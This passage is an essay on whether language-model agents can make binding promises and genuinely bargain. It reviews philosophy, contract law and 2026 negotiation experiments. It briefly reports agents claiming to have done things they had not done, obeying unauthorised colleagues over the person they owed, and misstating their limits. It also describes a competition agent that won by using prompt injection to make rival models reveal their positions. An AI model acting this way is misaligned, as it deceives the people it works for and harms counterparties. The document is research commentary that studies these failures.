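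Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. This is plausible for assertion, because a listener can partly believe a toddler. It fits promising less well. Marketing has to decide whether to plan on having a developer in March, and a partial promise is little help with that decision. The ability to promise may still develop gradually, even if each promise either binds or doesn't. American law, for example, usually lets a seventeen-year-old cancel a phone contract even if she understands it, because the law sets a fixed age for an ability that develops gradually.

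Sanctions also matter more for promises. If engineering broke a promise, marketing could make it worse offers next time, and engineering would then do worse at the goal in its prompt. Whether that would be bad *for engineering* depends on whether it wants anything. But marketing mainly needs the prospect of worse offers to affect what engineering does.

### The same words from a person and from a model

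Even if a model can make an offer, its words might be worth less than the same words from a person. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that readers care mainly about the thinking behind a text, so two identical texts can deserve different responses. A person who asserts something risks some reputation. Others can ask what she meant, trace where she heard it, and trust her less next time if she was wrong. TsviBT thinks a model's text has nobody behind it to question and no line of thought that will continue.

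Some commenters objected that models do investigate and correct themselves. TsviBT replied that models lack the deeper processes that produce new concepts, a claim that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. But TsviBT also argues that even if models had minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who published it.

Another comment helps show how far this applies to offers. It compares a post containing a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human-rights abuses. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. If a model wrote both posts, the number would keep its value because anyone can check it, but the veterans' accounts would become worthless.

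A bargaining message usually mixes the two kinds of content. When engineering writes that the migration costs $65,000 and that its team will be furious, marketing has to take its word for it, much as readers do with the veterans. The offer "I'll take $57,000" is more like the number, because marketing can test it by accepting and seeing whether the software records the split. Engineering's promise of a developer in March is harder to check, because marketing has to give up money in return before it can see whether the promise is kept. Until March, marketing has only engineering's record to go on, so TsviBT's point about reputation applies in full.

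Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that different kinds of utterance need different standards. A statement such as "It's raining" should match the weather, and advice should fit the listener's goals. Courts make a related distinction. The rule against hearsay, which TsviBT invokes, generally excludes second-hand reports of what somebody said. Austin had heard that American courts admit such a report if the words were a bet or a promise, because the report is then of something the person did.

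Someone else pointed out that much the same complaint applies to ghostwriters. That comparison is a problem for testimony, because a ghostwriter can't supply a veteran's memories. It isn't a problem for offers, since a company that signs an offer is bound by it even if a lawyer it has never met wrote the text. Another commenter described a live role-playing game in which the players, speaking in character, worked out the rules of a magic system together. The players really solved the puzzle, but a character's promise to repay a loan of gold would not have left anyone in debt after the game.

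### What contract law counts as assent

Searle used Dickens's Mr Pickwick to show that promising requires the right intention. Pickwick never promised to marry his landlady, Searle wrote, because he didn't mean to put himself under an obligation. But the novel's jury orders him to pay her £750. Real courts also decide largely by what people say and do.

The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Lucy and Zehmer were drinking in Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia when Zehmer wrote on the back of a bill that he and his wife would sell Lucy their farm for $50,000. Both Zehmers signed. Zehmer later said he had been joking and had whispered this to his wife. Virginia's highest court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious, and an intention he had kept from Lucy made no difference.

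Legislators have allowed programs to form contracts for people with no mind involved at the time. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act therefore applies even if a sceptic is right that the court was protecting Lucy's reasonable belief about what was in Zehmer's mind, and that nobody need have such a belief about software. The drafters finished the Act in 1999, though, so they were thinking of much simpler programs.

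In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting that countries can choose to enact. By default, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But if an agent sold a $65 bicycle for 65 cents, the buyer might be unable to rely on the sale, provided the owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the buyer should have known that.

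These rules don't settle whether the software promises anything. They bind the person using it, much as a father is responsible for the order when he sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. Williams and Bayne, who discuss this example, doubt that it fits ordinary chatbots, because usually nobody takes responsibility for the chatbot as the father does for his daughter. In Project Deal, somebody did take that responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* considers a harder case, in which a chatbot's words seem to create commitments that no person has taken on. It concludes that either the machine isn't speaking or people need a broader idea of responsibility. The budget case is an example of this harder case, since nobody owns the imaginary firm.

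### What agents do with their promises

Two experiments from October 2026 examined whether agents treat their promises as binding. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent can't keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes may well promise to send a reminder tomorrow, even though it can't. A promise can be empty because the agent lacks the necessary tool, won't be running at the time, or can't assign the work to the person who would have to do it.

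Tang and colleagues wrote or adapted 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," and gave them to models in five set-ups, some of which included a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to a human team. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made empty promises or claimed to have done things they hadn't in 45.9% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked questions instead. The same model also graded the replies, including its own.

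Telling the small models when they would run cut their failures nearly in half when they couldn't do what the user asked. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, and every model sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Searle thought that a sincere promise requires the speaker to believe the act is possible. A model that knows nothing about its own software could meet that requirement and still promise something impossible, but ignorance doesn't excuse a model that has a scheduler and doesn't use it.

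Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied promises that the agent could keep. In a simulated company chat, a member of staff asks the agent to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. The request is then cancelled by the person who asked, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a piece of software. Only the person to whom the agent owes the promise, or someone authorised by her or by company policy, can release the agent from it, so a manager can't do so by rank alone. The researchers created 1,440 episodes that varied who cancelled and how, and tested six models on 1,080 of them.

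The models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still booked the room it had promised in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled directly. It would acknowledge the cancellation and then make the booking a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this. But without a policy on cancellations, it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Forgetting explains part of this, since Qwen3.8-27B also failed to act in 31% of runs in which nobody had cancelled, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%.

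When the person who had made a request cancelled it and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two-thirds of runs. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8%. The simple rule of doing what the last speaker said predicts much of this behaviour, and an agent that follows it isn't treating a promise as something it owes to a particular person.

A paragraph explaining who may cancel a request fixed much of this, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. GPT-6 Luna, run without reasoning, scored 49% with the same paragraph and 83% when it also kept a ledger of its own commitments. So the models could often apply the rule once they were given it, but didn't reliably do so unprompted. Wei and colleagues also wrote the original promise into the agent's history, so the agent never chose to make it. That matters less than it would with a person, because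 a language-model agent has access to its earlier promises only as text in its history.

### What would bind the two heads next quarter

Even if the simulated company were real, its two department heads couldn't make a contract with each other, because their departments belong to the same company and a company can't contract with itself. Human department heads keep to an agreed budget because of the company's rules, their superiors and the prospect of dealing with each other again, all of which a simulated company could have too.

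Agreeing to split the money into $43,000 and $57,000 is easier than making the agreement last. Next quarter, both agents' prompts have to include the split, taken from a record that neither agent can change alone. Otherwise, engineering could ask for $65,000 as if the talks had never happened. The researcher could also program the software to reject any change, but then the split would hold regardless of what the agents had said, because nobody could alter it.

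Engineering's promise of a developer for a week in March requires more. The simulation has to reach March with engineering's agent still running, and engineering needs a developer and some way to assign one. Otherwise, the promise was empty from the start. Marketing also has to be able to claim the week or give it up. Engineering has to treat the promise as binding even after a passing remark from the finance director, unless the company's rules let the director cancel it. Engineering also has to lose something if it breaks the promise, such as part of its next budget or marketing's willingness to trade with it.

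If the engineering agent promises to lend marketing a developer in March, the promise binds it in practice only if it affects what the agent does. A researcher could simulate March twice, each time with an urgent repair that needs the same developer, and include the promise in the agent's history in only one run. If the agent kept the developer both times and never asked marketing to release it from the promise, the promise would have had no effect. If it lent the developer only in the run with the promise, or at least asked to be released before keeping the developer, it would be treating its promise much as a conscientious colleague does.

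If engineering broke its promise anyway, marketing would have a valid complaint under the company's rules. It is less clear that engineering would have wronged anyone, because that depends on whether marketing's agent can be wronged or was acting for someone who can be.

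## Experiments on what the agents' offers respond to

In the changed-limit test, a researcher reruns the talks with a new private limit for one party. The researcher can use the test without deciding whether an agent feels anything.

In the budget case, suppose a researcher raises engineering's limit from $50,000 to $60,000. Marketing still won't accept less than $35,000, so only $5,000 remains to bargain over, and Nash's rule now gives engineering $62,500 and marketing $37,500. An agent that copied typical budget conversations might still settle near the middle, perhaps at the $57,000 it accepted before, even though that is now $3,000 below its limit. Marketing's prompt hasn't changed, so if the split changes reliably, something in engineering's messages must have caused it.

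One run would prove little, because the same prompts can lead to different deals. The researcher would need perhaps a hundred runs with each limit, and more than two limits. An agent might follow the usual course of such talks and use its limit only as a veto, refusing any deal below it. Raising the limit to $60,000 would expose an agent that ignored its limit, but smaller changes are needed to expose one that used it only as a veto. Under Nash's rule, engineering receives

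(100,000 − marketing's limit + engineering's limit) / 2

so each extra dollar on its limit should bring it about 50 cents more, even when the old deal would still have been acceptable. The table shows what engineering would receive in each case, assuming that the usual course of the talks ends at $57,000.

| Engineering's limit | Nash's rule | Limit used only as a veto | Limit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
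| $45,000 | $55,000 | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| $50,000 | $57,500 | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| $55,000 | $60,000 | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| $60,000 | $62,500 | $60,000 | $57,000 |

Real agents needn't match Nash's figures, which are only a benchmark. A steady rise from row to row would be enough.

### Limits drawn at random

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, ran a close version of this test on a large scale, though their agents traded groceries and soap. In each trial for a kilogram of rice, the software drew a seller's limit between $1.20 and $2.10 and a buyer's limit between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and wrote a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached or passed the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The researchers ran 320 trials with each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus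 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

When both agents knew both limits, nearly every trial ended in a deal. With every model, the average price differed from Nash's midpoint by less than 7% of the gap between the limits. The average can't show that prices follow the limits, because an agent that traded rice at $2.10 every time would also match Nash's midpoint on average. Its price would respect every limit in the experiment, and its errors would cancel out because the software drew the two limits evenly on either side of $2.10.

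In more informative trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range for its opponent's. In theory the better-informed agent should get most of the gain, but with all five models it got less than half. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that knew the buyer's limit kept about 28% of the gain, and the uninformed buyer got 69%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious figure and the informed one conceded towards it. A fixed price of $2.10 couldn't produce this pattern, because the limits came from the same ranges as before. The offers therefore depended on what the prompts revealed about the limits, but the informed agents used this information to their own disadvantage.

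The agents also misrepresented their limits. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its lowest price by about $1. This helped protect the seller's limit by hiding it, as engineering's $65,000 migration did in the budget talks. The researchers treat "lying" as a metaphor and don't attribute intentions to the models.

The team then trained an older small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with its share of the gain as the reward. Trained buyers that knew both limits pushed prices down by about 45% of the gap between the two limits. One group of trained sellers pushed prices so high that, on average, the untrained buyers paid more than their limits. In one example, the trained version proposed prices beyond the other side's limit, but a reader who looked only at the wording would have missed the difference because the trained and untrained versions wrote nearly the same pleasantries.

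### A car sale with ten terms

Negotiators who have more than a price to settle can give up what matters little to them in exchange for what matters a lot. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied this at Salesforce with a simulated car sale. The buyer and seller had to settle the price and nine other terms, including the delivery date, the down payment, the value of the buyer's old car, the colour and the warranty. In each trial, the software drew new private weights for how much each agent cared about each term, and the prompt sorted them into "critical", "important" and "flexible". The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the team repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Both are 2025 models.

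The researchers varied who received a summary of the other side's priorities and ran 100 trials in each condition. In the scores below, 0 is the point where an agent would walk away and 1 is the best contract it could get.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
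| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The same happened with DeepSeek-R1, but the seller's loss was smaller.

The agents had noticed the information. The researchers used a language model to read each agent's written reasoning and list the priorities the agent attributed to the other side. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to sellers were correct.

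To find out where the agents went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two figures for each new offer:

concession = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms the agent thinks the other side cares about

own gain = average of *s* × Δ over the agent's own most important terms

Here Δ is the change in a term since the previous offer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of the term and −1 if less, and *s* is defined the same way for the agent's own wishes. Suppose a seller thinks the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery, and cuts the price by 0.1 and the delivery time by 0.2. Its concession is 0.3. Suppose also that the seller's own two priorities are a high price and a large down payment. If it raises the down payment by 0.3, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, so it gets something in return for the concession. If it leaves the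 down payment unchanged, its own gain is −0.05.

A good bargainer should usually have a positive own gain when it concedes. These agents' own gain was typically near zero or negative, and the better-informed agent tended to get the least in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different car models, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior charged practically nothing for it, since final prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those when the buyer gave way.

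In 123 trials in which the car was a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much weight price had in either agent's priorities. This counts against the view that the agents were bargaining, because the opening price, which is part of the conversation, seems to have had more influence than the priorities each agent had to protect.

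Parts of the design encouraged this, though. The agents saw three tiers instead of the exact weights, so agents with quite different weights could get the same instruction. Each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract in its permitted range, so almost any permitted contract was acceptable. Both sides also received prompts stressing the importance of a deal and, from the sixteenth turn, instructions to converge. People, too, drift towards the first figure they hear.

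In another experiment, the agents had to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give up and something to demand in return. The deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. In one case, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for its old car. The seller replied by offering the accessories if the buyer would accept $5,000 for the old car instead. Each proposal was sensible by itself, but they moved the old car's price in opposite directions.

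### Buyers who know the demand

The agents looked better in a supply-chain experiment. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had a buyer and a supplier agree on an order quantity and a total price. Each unit cost the supplier $30 and would sell for $60 in the buyer's shop. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Changing demand changes the most the buyer can pay without a loss, so the experiment is similar to the changed-limit test.

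Buyers that made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Suppliers that went first knew only that the two were equally likely, and they proposed 60.5, almost exactly halfway. The difference between the buyers' offers shows that they used their private information about demand, since an agent reciting a typical supply negotiation would have opened with the same quantity in both cases. This takes little strategic skill, because a buyer that expects to sell 80 units can simply ask for about that many.

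A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the supplier may then ask for less. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' reasoning in each turn and found such pretence in, on average, 13.8% of a high-demand buyer's turns and 1.3% of a low-demand buyer's. But buyers pretended least when their prompts made them impatient, which in theory is when they should have pretended most.

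The prompts stated each side's patience as a number, as in Rubinstein's theory. When the supplier was patient and the buyer impatient, the theory predicts that the buyer gets about 13% of the gain, and buyers got about 40%. When the buyer was the patient one, the prediction is about 91%, and buyers got about 71%. The buyers' share changed in the predicted direction, but by only about two-fifths of the predicted amount.

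Every prompt also told the agents to reject deals that would lose them money. Whether they did so depended heavily on the model:

- The weakest three, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B, made loss-making deals in 19.2% of negotiations.
- The middle three, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, did so in 0.6%.
- The strongest three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never did so when bargaining with copies of themselves.

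Most of the bad deals came from buyers that agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar, well-known failure, in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and their agent agreed to pay $900. Weak models seem to respect a limit unreliably, while strong ones nearly always do, at least when the prompt states the limit clearly.

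A sceptic can cite another of Liang and Xu's findings. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 70% of the gain with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. The costs, demand and instructions were the same, so the difference must come from tendencies the models acquired in training. The messages also affected the split. When Liang and Xu removed them and left only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini.

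### A competition between prompts

In a competition at MIT, people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents, and the organisers kept the model and the scenarios the same for everyone. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that made loss-making deals most often in Liang and Xu's experiments.

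In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an earlier report on the competition, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) scored the prompts for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but gained less from each one, while dominant agents gained more from the deals they reached. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. It gained little because so many of its counterparts walked away. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. It was told to build rapport as a therapist would, and then to use everything it had learned to get as much as it could.

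The walkouts are more relevant to the sceptic's question than the warmth is. The counterparts could refuse, and whether they did depended on how the other side behaved. But an agent that leaves a profitable deal because the other side was rude is responding to the tone of the conversation, not to its own interests. People do this out of anger, while GPT-4o-mini may have done it because insults often come before walkouts in the text it learned from. A simpler possibility is that the ruthless agents also asked for more, and their counterparts left because of the figures.

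The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting instructions in its messages that got the other side's model to reveal its bargaining position. This is closer to reading someone's private notes than to bargaining. It is also evidence that the victims weren't negotiating, because an agent that gives away its limit when told to isn't protecting it. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to work out its priorities and walk-away point before making any offers.

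### Agents compared with people

*LLM Rationalis?* reported that models bargain in much the same way whatever the situation. It used four OpenAI models that are now old: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The task was to negotiate the price of a house, with a limit of $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer. In the basic version with free conversation, people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The researchers then told one or both agents that they were desperate, or that they had good alternatives and no need to hurry. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the seller was desperate or had good alternatives.

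The evidence in *LLM Rationalis?* that the agent is reciting a script is weaker than it looks. The prompts gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, which may explain why so many deals ended there. The researchers changed the pressure on each side but kept both sides' limits the same. Their human figures come only from the basic sale, so the experiment can't show how much people would have adjusted.

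*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips without exchanging messages. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private, randomly drawn value for each of the other colours. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the best of the model agents achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o.

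GPT-4o and the people got similar results in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, while models often offered more than they asked for and sometimes proposed trades that would have lost them money. But the researchers designed the game themselves, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen transcripts of it, and an agent that ignored what its own chips were worth would struggle to do as well as people.

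Newer agents compare better with people. *PieArena* (2026) tested frontier agents on business-school cases and found that they negotiate at the level of MBA students. In its announcement, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, the team states that its agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. Yale also analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

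The ultimatum game offers a different way to test for copying, since a model that repeated the published results would usually offer close to half. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found average offers spread far more widely:

| Model | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% |
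| Mistral 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% |

The models' explanations showed little sign that the models were copying published experiments. Some were odd, such as Mistral's advice that one person keep $1 out of $10 so as not to be "completely destitute". Araujo and Uhlig warn, however, that such explanations don't reliably show what produced an offer.

The offers also depended on whose money was at stake. The researchers estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of a $10 stake when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Three of the other models also kept more when advising someone. One explanation is that a model playing for itself has no use for the money. That would support the view that an agent needs someone to bargain for, or at least a clear instruction about what to protect. But this explanation doesn't fit Mistral, which was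 slightly more generous with a person's money than with its own.

### Whether bad bargaining is still bargaining

Some of these agents bargained very badly, but so do many people. Suppose a woman buying a flat learns that the seller has to move by Friday, but raises her offer anyway because she is afraid of losing the flat. We would still say she was negotiating, even though she wasted her advantage, much as the informed sellers did in the car experiment.

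Her offer is a mistake because she wanted to pay less. If she had been as indifferent to the price as Ruth, the same offer would not have been bad bargaining. So before calling an agent a bad bargainer, researchers need evidence that its offers depend on a goal, even if it pursues that goal clumsily. The buyers in the supply-chain experiment easily meet this condition. The car sellers probably do too, since they followed the buyer's priorities and went wrong by asking too little in return. GPT-4o-mini's unchanging $225,000 is the most doubtful case, though its prompt may partly explain it.

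Researchers also shouldn't demand more of agents than of people. Few human heads of engineering would gain exactly 50 cents for each dollar added to their limit, and some would gain nothing because they hate arguing. A reasonable minimum standard is that an agent refuses deals below its limit and tends to raise its offers when the limit rises. GPT-5.2 and the other strong models in Liang and Xu's experiments come close to meeting this standard, though the experiments used demand and patience in place of the limit. GPT-4o-mini often accepts deals below its limit.

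A sceptic may reply that this dependence is imitation too. The model probably did learn much of it from books and transcripts, where plenty of sellers with high costs hold out for high prices. But an agent can copy what such sellers say, such as "I can't go below $50,000", whatever its own limit is. To copy how their offers depend on their costs, it has to use its own limit to decide what to offer and what to refuse, which is what those sellers did.

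### Why good results would not show feeling

Even perfect results on the changed-limit test would not be evidence that an agent feels anything, because a few lines of code that applied Nash's formula would also pass. The best player in the chip game, ahead of both people and language models, was a program that nobody thinks wanted the chips. It estimated the other players' private values from what they accepted and refused, then proposed whatever trade had the highest expected profit. It achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain.

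Poor results would not be evidence that the agents lack feelings either. A frightened employee who takes the first offer may feel very strongly about the money, even though her limit has little effect on what she accepts.

The agents in the MIT competition also rated their experience of each negotiation on a questionnaire designed for people. Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the agents' ratings and those of people who had negotiated with the same kinds of agents. The agent that used prompt injection got some of the worst ratings from its counterparts. A model that learned from people how to describe feelings could give the same answers whether or not anything had bothered it, so these ratings don't show that the counterparts resented the agent.
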